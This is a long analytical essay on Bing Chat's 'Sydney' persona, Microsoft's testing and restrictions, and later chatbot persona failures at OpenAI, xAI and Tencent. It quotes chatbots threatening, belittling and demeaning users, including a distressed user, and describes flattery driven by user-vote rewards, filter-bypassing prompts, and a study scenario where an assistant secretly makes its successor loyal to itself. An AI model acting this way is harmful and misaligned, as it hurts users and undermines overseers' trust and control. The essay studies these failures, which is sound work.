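A Microsoft tester could have had a conversation like Kevin Roose's in January, before the public release. Roose was one person typing for two hours, and a tester would have had the advantage of already knowing the name Sydney. The *Avatar* argument required only that the chatbot make a mistake and a user point it out. Testers in the autumn of 2022 could not have had that exact argument, because the chatbot would have been right to insist that the year was 2022, but any other mistake could have started a similar one.

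Besides hostile users seeking dangerous information, the model in the conversation simulator could have played a customer who politely corrects an error, a lonely person who wants company, or a reporter who asks about the product's failures.

Microsoft explained the gap by saying it had not foreseen "social entertainment" as a use for the chatbot. Its experience with Tay, an earlier chatbot, may also have influenced what it looked for. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew it within a day because it had begun posting racist and sexist messages. Mollman reported that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said on a podcast in February 2023 that the company had needed to solve the problems behind Tay before it could go on. Testers trying to prevent another Tay would check for slurs and for users teaching the chatbot to repeat them. The abuse in the best-known Bing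 Chat transcripts is different because it is personal to the user and often contains no words that a filter would flag.

Parakhin's team at Microsoft had tried to make the chatbot misbehave. They may have tried the wrong provocations, given up too soon, or tested a version that behaved better than the one Microsoft released. They may also have seen an occasional rude reply and considered it too rare to matter. Parakhin's surprise makes that last possibility less likely for his own team, but he wasn't speaking for every tester at the two companies.

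### The trials in India and Indonesia

Microsoft had also tested chatbots called Sydney on members of the public. Parakhin said these tests were mostly in India and Indonesia. Business Today's *Microsoft's Bing AI chatbot 'Sydney' was secretly tested in India for years* (2023) found traces of the trials in old posts on Microsoft's support forums. Microsoft had not mentioned India when it announced the new Bing.

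Parakhin wrote that Sydney had run in trials in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type".

On 23 November 2022, eleven weeks before the launch, a user in India named Deepa Gupta posted exactly this type of feedback on Microsoft's support forum. The chatbot had become rude after Gupta compared it to a robot called Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, it answered, "You cannot report me to anyone," and called Gupta alone, powerless, "irrelevant and doomed". When Gupta mentioned sharing screenshots, it called this "a futile and desperate attempt" and suggested that Gupta was delusional or paranoid. Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, quoted another passage, in which the chatbot called itself "perfect and superior" and wrote, "I am beyond your feedback."

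A Microsoft representative replied on the forum that she was not sure she understood and asked whether this was "regarding a Bing issue". Another user wrote that the bot needed to be removed or fixed completely.

Fortune could not independently confirm that the chatbot had written these replies, and Microsoft did not comment on them. The forum is now offline, but an archived copy of the thread survives. The date is good evidence that the replies were genuine, because Gupta posted in November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out and months before the news carried transcripts that a forger could have imitated. The replies closely resemble those later conversations, even in their contempt for being reported. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, first took the post for a hoax and then decided that it wasn't one.

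Parakhin later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases, according to Semafor, a news site. Semafor's writer conceded that an executive can't read every forum post. But Parakhin's claim was weak even before anyone found the complaint, because most people who get a rude answer from a search engine close the window without reporting it, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that nothing went wrong. Suppose ten of the 100,000 conversations in a trial turn hostile, and each insulted user has a one in twenty chance of complaining somewhere that the company checks. The company then has about a 60 percent chance of hearing nothing.

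### Was GPT-4 already in India?

If the hostile replies Gupta received came from GPT-4, Microsoft had a public report of hostility from a version of the model it was about to launch. If they came from an older Microsoft model, hostility had appeared without GPT-4. The model's size would then be a less likely cause, and something the old and new chatbots shared, such as their character, rules or sample dialogues, would be a more likely one.

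For years Microsoft maintained that the model it had tested in India was an older one. The question became part of a dispute over safety reviews in June 2024, when the New York Times published an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In the interview, which the NZ Herald reprinted, he said that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. The two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review new models for major risks before their release. Kokotajlo said he was told that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval. He also said the board learned from a series of reports that Bing was behaving strangely toward users, and did nothing to stop the wider launch.

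Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw denied this. He said the tests in India had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model. He also said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it. Microsoft has separately written that the joint board's processes date from 2021 and that GPT-4 went through them.

Later accounts favour Kokotajlo. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an extract from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, and describes the extract as based on insider accounts. According to the summary, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, failed to tell his board that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety committee's approval. In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that the test had bypassed the safety board and that OpenAI had advised against it.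 They drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. One of their named sources, the former OpenAI researcher Jacob Hilton, said the incident had been "kind of completely ignored".

Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, also reported that, after the article appeared, Microsoft confirmed it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, which would reverse Shaw's denial. Madhyamam does not quote the confirmation, so it is unclear whether Microsoft also admitted that it had skipped the review.

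Rosie Campbell, who had worked at OpenAI, also testified about this in 2026, in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency news and data site, she said Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before the safety board had evaluated it. By the same account, the model itself posed no major risk, and she was concerned mainly about the precedent.

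The accounts still don't fully agree. If OpenAI advised against the test, somebody there knew of it in advance, but in Kokotajlo's version the safety board learned of it only from reports of odd behaviour. Both could be true if the people who gave the advice were not on the board. Microsoft's claim that GPT-4 passed a review could also be true if the review took place after the trial in India and before the February launch.

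None of this establishes that Gupta was talking to GPT-4. The timing allows it, since OpenAI had shared the model in the summer, but Parakhin described Sydney's development as a series of gradual iterations, and a company can easily run an old and a new model in the same country at once. If Kokotajlo is right that the safety board received a series of reports, Gupta's post was not an isolated complaint, and Microsoft had less excuse for missing it. But Kokotajlo was repeating what he had heard, and no one has published the reports.

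### OpenAI's warning

The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had urged Microsoft early that year to move more slowly. OpenAI's team reportedly warned that it was risky to release a chatbot based on a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained further, and that reducing inaccurate or bizarre replies would take time. Microsoft told TheWrap that it would not discuss "rumors or speculation" (*Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)*).

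Anonymous sources in a partnership that had turned into a rivalry deserve some caution. The same people described resentment on both sides. Some Microsoft employees feared that ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released with a few weeks' notice, would steal attention from Bing. OpenAI had a commercial reason to want a slower Bing, and anyone there who spoke to a reporter in June had a motive to remember the company as having been right. Still, the warning is plausible, because OpenAI was in the middle of the six months it spent adjusting GPT-4 with human feedback and knew better than anyone how the unfinished model behaved.

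Even if the report is accurate, the warning was general. "Bizarre" describes Sydney's behaviour, but an engineer wouldn't have known from that word to test arguments about the date or conversations about love. To act on the warning, Microsoft would have had to delay the release for more training or release the chatbot to fewer people. Either would have reduced its lead over Google.

Some at Microsoft argued that Bing could learn from the way the public was using ChatGPT, according to an Ars Technica article, reposted by HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer-security response centre, that summarised the Journal's report. By February, people had been talking to ChatGPT for more than two months, so OpenAI's records would have included many conversations in which users argued, confided or tried to draw out a hidden personality. That makes it harder to accept that Microsoft could not have envisioned people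 using Bing for social entertainment, although it is not known whether OpenAI would have shared those records.

### Press coverage that did not exist yet

Part of the February trouble did depend on the launch. Before 7 February, Bing could not find articles about an aggressive Sydney, a tweet containing its leaked rules or forum advice on provoking it. The chatbot called Marvin von Hagen a "threat" partly because its search turned up what he had published about it, including a tweet that no tester could have found in January.

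Testers could, however, have put a made-up news story about the chatbot's unreliability in the context themselves, added a post by a named person who had published its instructions, and then asked about that person. Ars Technica's two recruits later did nearly the same thing with a real article.

Microsoft had reason to anticipate this. The metaprompt included an instruction to keep Sydney's rules confidential, so somebody expected users to ask for them. Microsoft also runs a search engine, so it knew that anything people published about a popular product would appear in its search results.

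The scale of the public's effort was harder to simulate. After a few exchanges became famous, thousands of people tried to produce their own, copying and improving the prompts that worked. A red team of a few dozen can't match this or predict which story the newspapers will pick up. Testers could have discovered that hostile coverage made the chatbot worse, but they couldn't have known how much of it there would be.

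### Could Microsoft have found this in the lab?

Microsoft and its executives repeatedly argued that lab work was not enough. In its post on the first week, Microsoft wrote that building such a product "can't be done solely in the lab". Yusuf Mehdi told Axios that month, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes his remark as an example of testing "in the wild". Scott went further, telling Roose that things like their conversation "would be impossible to discover in the lab".

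Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made the argument most fully in an interview with Wired in June 2023. He said the company had not launched Sydney on the first day he saw it because it had to build a "safety harness", but it knew that it couldn't do all the alignment in the lab. He argued that developers have to align a model "in the world and not in some simulation". Windows Central's *OpenAI's GPT-4 helped Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella live a childhood dream* shows that he was answering a question about calls for a six-month pause in AI development. His remarks can look like a reply to OpenAI's warning because Ars Technica printed them beside news of it, which had appeared the same day. OnMSFT reported that his interviewer, Steven Levy, had also suggested to him that the Bing launch was arguably premature.

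In general, finding very rare failures takes more conversations than any test team can hold. Suppose one conversation in a million goes wrong. Testers who pick conversations at random would need about three million for a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure. At ten minutes each, that is 500,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for 250 people. A public release produces that many conversations in days. Some failures also involve the public's behaviour, which is hard for testers to anticipate.

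Scott's version is wrong about the conversation he was discussing, because a patient employee could have reproduced nearly everything in it. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, the same calculation gives 30,000 tests and 5,000 hours, or one working week for 125 people. Microsoft had just announced an investment of billions of dollars in OpenAI and could have afforded that. If the testers had deliberately argued with the chatbot, the work might have taken an afternoon.

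Microsoft could also have tested at a scale between the laboratory and a waiting list that it planned to open to millions within weeks. Ten conversations each from 3,000 invited users would have produced the 30,000. Microsoft could also have asked those users to report anything odd, which would have made a lack of reports more informative than it was from strangers in India. A small group would also have published less for Bing to retrieve.

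The Decoder defended the launch differently, arguing that large AI models can realise their benefits only if companies develop them together with society. A company can hold this view and still tell people they are taking part in that development, but users in the Indian trial reportedly did not know they were talking to GPT-4.

The trials are also the fact hardest to reconcile with Nadella's argument, because Microsoft had already tested Sydney outside a simulation. It had been running versions of the chatbot among ordinary users since 2020, and at least one of them had described the problem in detail, with quotations, on a site that Microsoft ran. That post had been public for 76 days when the preview opened.

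## Did Microsoft's restrictions remove the Sydney persona?

Microsoft's restrictions of February 2023 made the Sydney persona much harder to reach, but as far as outsiders can tell, most of them did not change the model. To remove a persona from a model, a company has to train the model further or replace it. Microsoft mainly shortened conversations, rewrote the metaprompt and cut off chats on certain subjects. Such measures can protect users, but the persona may return when the company relaxes them or someone bypasses them.

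### Shorter conversations

Microsoft's 17 February cap allowed five turns per conversation and fifty per day. After the fifth turn, the software prompted the user to start a new topic and, as Microsoft explained, cleared the context. The next conversation used the same model with an empty context. This kept hostile replies from building up, but it could not prevent a hostile first reply like the one Marvin von Hagen probably received. The cap also made it harder to break the chatbot's rules. As Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* pointed out, this usually took a series of crafted messages, which are hard to fit into five turns.

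Microsoft announced the first increase in the chat limits after only four days, in *The new Bing and Edge*, and said that many users had asked for longer chats. Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* and Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023) recorded most of the later increases.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day |
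|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| By mid-March | 10, then 15 | 120, then 150 |
| Mid-March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

By June, Microsoft was allowing conversations of 30 turns, twice the 15 questions at which it had first reported problems. The invented model that has a 1 percent chance of starting a quarrel in each reply and never recovers would write about 4.2 hostile replies on average in 30 turns, nearly thirty times as many as in five. If the cap alone had been preventing hostile replies, many new transcripts of them should have appeared in the summer of 2023, but the next ones to attract wide coverage came in February 2024. People may have lost interest in provoking the chatbot, but more likely Microsoft had changed something else in the meantime.

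### Subjects that ended a conversation

On the day of the cap, Microsoft also stopped the chatbot from discussing itself, Popular Science reported. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Bing AI Ends Chat When Prompted About ‘Feelings’* (2023) describes a conversation that reporter Davey Alba had with it five days later. She thanked the chatbot for being so cheerful. It replied politely, and Bing suggested several follow-up questions, including "How do you feel about being a search engine?" She clicked on that one, and the chatbot wrote that it preferred not to continue the conversation. When she asked whether she could call it Sydney as a pretend name, it answered, "This conversation is over. Goodbye."

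Bing itself had suggested the question that ended the chat, so Microsoft had apparently put a new rule or filter on top of a system that still generated such questions. In *Microsoft Has “Lobotomized” Its Rebellious Bing AI*, Tangermann reported getting the same apology as Alba, word for word, for practically every query beyond simple fact-checking. An identical sentence in different conversations is more likely to come from a filter or a fixed instruction than from a change in the model's character.

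Microsoft did not publish the new instructions. In May 2023, von Hagen posted the system prompt of GitHub Copilot Chat, a programming assistant from a Microsoft subsidiary. The prompt's rules seem to prohibit behavior like Sydney's. The assistant could not be accusing, rude or defensive, and had to refuse to discuss life, existence or sentience. If it disagreed with the user, it had to stop replying and end the conversation. Bing's own metaprompt reportedly gained similar rules.

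Ending the conversation at the first disagreement would have prevented the quarrel about *Avatar*, but the user would still have had the wrong date. Jacob Aron, an editor at New Scientist, complained at the time that Microsoft had restricted the chatbot "to the point of being useless", and that being unable to correct a known falsehood made the underlying problem worse. Tangermann found that the chatbot still made false claims after the restrictions. When he asked whether the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, it said yes, although a telescope in Chile had taken one in 2004.

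The restrictions also interrupted harmless conversations. A researcher asked Bing how scientists had described the behaviour of frogs whose brains they had destroyed, a standard subject in the history of physiology. While the chatbot was writing a paragraph that touched on unconscious intentions, the filter deleted the paragraph and ended the chat.

Other users complained of very short answers, and programmers said they could no longer work through a complicated problem with the chatbot. Some people missed Sydney's company more than its answers. Peter Yang, a product manager at the games company Roblox, said the chatbot was supposed to give answers, but people wanted to feel a connection.

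Many users said that Microsoft had "lobotomized" the chatbot, and a few believed it was sentient. The word implies damage to the model, but everything they could observe in that first week, including the curt goodbyes, could have come from the cap, the filter and the metaprompt. The model may have been as capable of writing Sydney's replies as before.

### A choice of tone

Microsoft said in its 15 February post that it was looking for a way to give users more control over the chatbot's style. When the three modes arrived at the start of March, Microsoft presented them as a choice between short, search-focused answers and longer, more descriptive ones. Mikhail Parakhin said that the modes also used differently trained models, so they are the only measure from those weeks with public evidence of a change to the model. It is unknown whether any of the new models had lost the Sydney persona.

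The same update loosened some restrictions. Microsoft said it had fixed behaviours that "unnecessarily constrained responses or made them appear defensive or adversarial". This wording could describe either Sydney's outbursts or the abrupt endings that had replaced them.

Parakhin also announced a new metaprompt, "Prompt v96", as Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023) reported. He said that it would change the chatbot's tone and relax some constraints, that Microsoft needed it before allowing more turns, and that his team had "iterated on prompts a lot". Microsoft was evidently controlling much of the chatbot's character through text that the model read before each conversation. The earlier character can return if other text in the context outweighs those instructions. Gizmodo had written in February that Sydney seemed to be dead, but for the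 rest of 2023 users could still get replies in Sydney's voice with some effort.

### Copilot's threats in February 2024

A year after the launch, Roose described the effects of his column in *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife*. He wrote that Microsoft had neutralized Sydney's outbursts and that other companies had removed anything resembling a strong personality from their chatbots. He had heard that engineers at one of those companies had made not breaking up his marriage the top priority for an upcoming release.

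Before the end of that month, users were posting threats from Copilot, as Microsoft now called the chatbot. *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot* (Davalos and Bass, 2024) described two of the conversations. In one, a Reddit user who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder asked Copilot not to use emojis, because they would cause extreme pain. Copilot used one, apologised, used three more, and wrote that it did not care whether the user lived or died. In the other, Colin Fraser, a data scientist in Vancouver, asked whether he should end it all. Copilot first told him he had a lot to live for, then took this back and suggested he might not be a worthy person.

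Other users got a character called SupremacyAGI, which claimed to rule humanity and demanded worship. Windows Central (2024) reproduced a post announcing that Sydney was back.

Microsoft said it had strengthened its filters. It blamed "a small number of prompts" deliberately written to bypass its safety systems, and said people using the service as intended would not see such replies. This explanation is reasonable for SupremacyAGI, and the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Exploit Causes Threatening and Manipulative Responses* (2024), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, also attributes the godlike persona to specific prompts. But it doesn't explain Fraser's conversation well, since he denied having done anything sneaky. A chatbot for the general public also has to expect that a person in real distress might ask the same question he did.

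The exchange about emojis may have worked like the argument about *Avatar*. Once Copilot had used an emoji that it had been told would hurt the user, the model had to continue a text in which the speaker had just hurt someone. An apology was a plausible continuation after one emoji, but after four it was more plausible that the speaker did not care. This is only a guess, but it would explain how Copilot could become cruel to a user who had asked for kindness and shown no hostility.

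Copilot's resemblance to Sydney does not show that the two were the same persona. Copilot called itself Copilot or SupremacyAGI. The original model might still have been running in one of the modes, a newer model might have learned Sydney's manner from published transcripts, or the prompts might have led almost any model to play a villain. Trying the same prompts on several models, including one trained only on text from before February 2023, would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but Microsoft did not say which model had written the replies.

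On 6 August 2024, a user reported that Microsoft had removed the Creative mode option from Copilot Pro, the paid version. Some of Sydney's admirers believed that this mode still used the original model. Microsoft never confirmed that, and it may have replaced the model behind Creative mode at any time since March 2023. If the admirers were right, the public lost access to the original model only then, eighteen months after the launch.

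### How a persona can outlast its model

By then, the internet was full of Sydney's conversations. Gwern Branwen had argued soon after the launch that this made the persona immortal. A chatbot with a search engine can retrieve descriptions of Sydney during a conversation, as Bing Chat did. He also argued that because developers train new models on text from the internet, later models would learn from the articles, posts and screenshots to predict what Sydney would write. They would learn about Sydney the same way they learn about presidents and fictional characters, and the name alone might be enough to make them write as Sydney.

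In the simulator theory's formula, a model learns from transcripts how Sydney would write, $P(\text{next text} \mid \text{Sydney}, \text{context})$. But the chance that an assistant turns into Sydney when nobody has asked for that character depends mainly on how likely the character is in that context, $P(\text{Sydney} \mid \text{context})$. Branwen's argument therefore makes it very likely that later models can write as Sydney, but gives less reason to think that they will do so unprompted.

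A demonstration on 2 August 2024 supports the claim about ability. The Twitter user xlr8harder showed that Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, could produce a rant about Kevin Roose in Sydney's voice. Meta's model had never been part of Bing, so Sydney's manner no longer depended on Microsoft's model. But the user was trying to get Sydney, and a base model can imitate anyone who appears often enough in its training data. The imitation therefore doesn't suggest that Meta's chatbots would act like Sydney unprompted.

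Branwen later pointed to cases closer to his prediction. People had reported Sydney-like characters in Copilot and in Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, and he thought both might have come from the published chats, given when they appeared. The Claude case is more interesting because an old Microsoft model can't explain it. But the timing is weak evidence, since the training data for every model from that period also included decades of fiction about resentful computers.

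### What chatbots wrote about Kevin Roose

When Roose gave chatbots his name or asked them about his work, some of the replies were disparaging or openly hostile, according to Longreads. In The New York Times' *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?* (2024), he concluded that the systems had learned to associate him with the end of a prominent chatbot. "In other words, they saw me as a threat," he wrote. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told him that chatbots are highly suggestible and that text a model memorizes from the internet is "memorialized" in it.

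The web developer Baldur Bjarnason objected to the word "threat". In his view, a hostile reply means only that hostility is the most common response to Roose's name online.

The two men agree that the hostility came from published text, and that is enough to support Roose's first sentence. His second sentence adds a point of view, and he needs more evidence for that than a hostile reply. Bjarnason's explanation also goes further than the evidence, because nobody had counted what people write about Roose, and much of it is ordinary discussion of his journalism. A model might have read neutral articles about him and still written a hostile reply, because it was playing an AI and predicted that an AI would resent the man who had exposed Sydney.

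One could test this by asking a model to give its opinion of Roose twice, once as an AI and once as a librarian. If Bjarnason is right, both answers should be hostile, but if the hostility comes from the AI role, the librarian's answer should be fairly neutral. Web search would have to be off, since a chatbot that looks Roose up reads about Sydney before it answers, whatever its training data contained.

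### Does reading about bad AI make a model worse?

The best evidence on the wider question comes from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which compares models trained from scratch that differed only in their training text about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, along with unfriendly descriptions of fictional machines such as HAL 9000, which removed about 9 percent of the documents. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1 percent of invented documents, including news articles, research papers and film plots. These documents showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and behaving well for the other.

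The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations with two possible actions. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the assistant's own goals. The invented documents covered situations like 2,671 of these. The researchers used the other 1,503 to test whether the effect would spread to situations the documents had not covered.

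| What the model read | Bad choices, covered situations | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| The same, plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary web text, plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary writing about AI does seem to make a model's choices worse, since removing it reduced bad choices by 14 points in the situations the documents covered and 18 points in the others. Adding more bad examples had little effect, raising the rate of bad choices by 6 points in the covered situations and not at all in the others. Random answers would give a rate of 50 percent, so the model trained on millions of stories about treacherous AI had almost no preference.

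Tice and colleagues then trained all four of these base models in the same way to act as assistants. With a system prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model pretrained on ordinary text chose badly 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI. The model pretrained with extra bad examples also chose badly less often than the one pretrained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has already learned to recognise it. However, when they added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm remained after the assistant training.

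The experiment supports the general idea behind Branwen's argument, but it is weak evidence that Sydney's transcripts have changed how later assistants behave. It added about 5 billion tokens of documents in the main phase of training. If a training set of 500 billion tokens contained 10,000 pages about Sydney, with 1,000 tokens each, those pages would total 10 million tokens. That is one five-hundredth of the amount that raised the rate of bad choices by 6 points. Sydney's transcripts might have more effect per page, because they describe one consistent, named character that really was a company's assistant, but the experiment did not test this.

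It also measured single choices between two written options. Sydney's failures occurred in conversation, often after somebody had corrected or provoked the chatbot, and a model that chooses well between written options might still become hostile in an argument. The models were far smaller than current ones, and training was too expensive to repeat each run and see how much the results varied by chance. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same text, one with every page about Sydney removed, and put both through arguments like the one about *Avatar*. It would also need a third copy, with an equal number of unrelated pages removed instead, to check that any difference came from the missing subject rather than from having less text.

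A developer who worries about a new model inheriting the Sydney persona would probably gain more from adding examples of well-behaved AI to the training data than from filtering out the Sydney transcripts. Adding such documents lowered the rate of bad choices much further than filtering did, and combining the two worked about as well as adding the documents alone. The added documents lowered the finished assistants' scores by 2 to 4 points on average across seven tests of ability. Many of the documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it, so these models were also trained on descriptions of bad behaviour.

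## Which later persona failures were also found by the public?

Several companies have since learned from users that a chatbot's character had gone wrong. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT flatter people. That July, Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, praised Hitler, and in January 2026 a Chinese chatbot insulted a man who had asked it to fix some code. OpenAI and Grok's developer, xAI, explained their failures in more detail than Microsoft explained Bing Chat's, but outsiders can check little of what they wrote.

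### ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. By the weekend, people were noticing that it agreed too readily and praised them too much, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025). OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

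OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which appeared while the company was withdrawing the update, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, published on 2 May, described the training. OpenAI scores a model's replies with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

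Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. A small example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply one point more than a flattering one, and users' votes give the flattering reply two points more. If the votes have weight $w$ and the main signal has weight $1-w$, the honest reply leads by

$$(1-w)\times 1 - w\times 2 = 1-3w.$$

Suppose $w$ starts at zero and two changes each add 0.2 to it. With either change alone, the honest reply still leads by 0.4 points. With both, it trails by 0.2, and training starts to push the model toward flattery. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's other changes concerned memory and fresher data, so they would have acted less directly than a second increase in the weight given to votes. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment.

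Before the launch, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good, including those on behaviour. It then ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who got the new model seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talk to every new model, and some said this one "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with malicious users, as Microsoft's testing had two years earlier.

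OpenAI had to weigh good test results against a few colleagues' unease. It launched the update because the users who tried it had liked it, and later called that decision "the wrong call". Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, was fairly sympathetic. It estimated that a company checks hundreds of signals before a release, and wrote that relying on qualitative judgments feels risky.

But the A/B test was much weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had relied partly on users' votes both to train the model and to judge it. A model that had learned to win votes by flattering people would also do well in the test. Microsoft had made a similar mistake when it cited Bing Chat's thumbs-up rate as a sign of success.

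OpenAI reacted quickly once the update was public. By Sunday 27 April it knew something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. According to Fortune, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Tuesday that free users had the old version back and paying users should get it later that day.

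That was four days after the rollout finished. OpenAI could move this fast because it had an earlier version of the same product that people had used without much complaint. Microsoft had nothing comparable in February 2023, so it could only restrict Bing Chat or close it.

The flattery was common enough for users to notice within two days, so it was not a rare failure that a limited number of tests could easily miss. Some of OpenAI's testers had probably seen it too, but had no name or measurement for it.

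Users may also be less likely to report flattery than hostility. When a chatbot calls them evil, they know at once that something is wrong, but they may be pleased when it praises a bad idea of theirs. A New York Times article about people whom a chatbot's answers had sent "spiraling" prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the April update. People in that state are unlikely to press the thumbs-down button. The public caught the flattery in April because it was crude, and a subtler version might have lasted much longer.

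### Grok's antisemitism in July 2025

Grok answers posts on X publicly from its own account. On 8 July 2025 it wrote antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". It made some of the Nazi references without being asked, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior' and blames 'MechaHitler' on a bad update* (2025).

xAI apologised three days later. It said that a change to the surrounding software, made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, had unexpectedly brought back a set of old instructions that the company no longer meant to use. The change was live for 16 hours before xAI switched off Grok's replies on X.

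To find out which instructions mattered, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the system and checking whether the behaviour changed. Willison (2025) reproduced the result. xAI blamed three lines that told Grok to do the following: tell it like it is and not be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct"; understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in the reply; and reply "just like a human" and be engaging. By xAI's account, these lines made Grok put engagement above its values and reinforce whatever views a thread already contained, including hate speech.

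Parts of Grok's failure were very similar to Bing Chat's. Sydney's rules also called for engaging replies, and they stated that Sydney was not an assistant. Microsoft complained that Bing Chat copied the tone of the messages it received, whereas xAI instructed Grok to do so. Both chatbots had strangers' writing in their context, from web pages for Bing Chat and posts for Grok.

Microsoft never published such an experiment on Sydney's metaprompt. xAI published its conclusion but not its results, and the conclusion is incomplete, because the same three lines would not make every model praise Hitler. On 12 July Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem by changing the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reported.

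Musk and his company can both be right. Suppose the three lines multiply the odds of an extremist character appearing by 100. If the character's probability in a model starts at one in a million, it rises to about one in 10,000, and hardly anyone sees the character. If it starts at one in 1,000, it rises to about one in 11. Deleting the lines fixes the second model, but so would training that made the character rarer. Testing other companies' models with the old instructions could show whether the lines or the training matters more.

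The statement Engadget quotes doesn't mention any testing before the change. More tests of the model itself might not have helped, because the problem was in what the software added to Grok's context. xAI would have had to test the finished product with the instructions it was receiving. That work is less interesting than red-teaming and easy to skip when a code change looks minor.

It is also unclear whether xAI or the public noticed the bad replies first. xAI said it observed them on the morning of 8 July and began investigating immediately, but it didn't say whether its own monitoring or users' complaints had alerted it. Grok had posted the replies publicly, so anyone on X could read them as soon as xAI could.

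xAI removed the old code, reorganised the system and published Grok's new system prompt. Some users asked for MechaHitler back, and one complained that xAI had lobotomized Grok, the same complaint that Bing Chat's admirers had made.

### Insults, unwanted comfort and goblins

The case most like the *Avatar* argument happened in China. In early January 2026, a user asked Yuanbao, Tencent's chatbot, to debug and change a website's code. It replied, "Why are you so annoying?" (translated by EyeShenzhen, 2026), and then told him to get lost. The Star's *It's HAL out there* (2026) reported that it insulted him twice within two hours and asked whether he couldn't debug the code himself. He posted screenshots and a screen recording.

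Tencent apologised and called the replies a "low-probability anomaly". It said it had checked its logs and found that the user had done nothing to cause them. It also denied that a person had written them, according to TechNode's *Tencent probes abusive language incident involving Yuanbao AI assistant* (2026). OECD's *Tencent Yuanbao AI Insults User Due to Model Malfunction* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, also records no provocation, but it relies on Tencent's statement.

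This makes the case valuable, because a company with access to the records has confirmed that a chatbot became abusive toward a user who behaved normally. Microsoft never confirmed that about any particular conversation. But calling the replies a "low-probability anomaly" only describes how rare they were, without explaining why the model produced them. One guess is that programmers' forums contain many irritated replies to people who keep asking for changes, and that several rounds of corrections made the conversation resemble such a thread.

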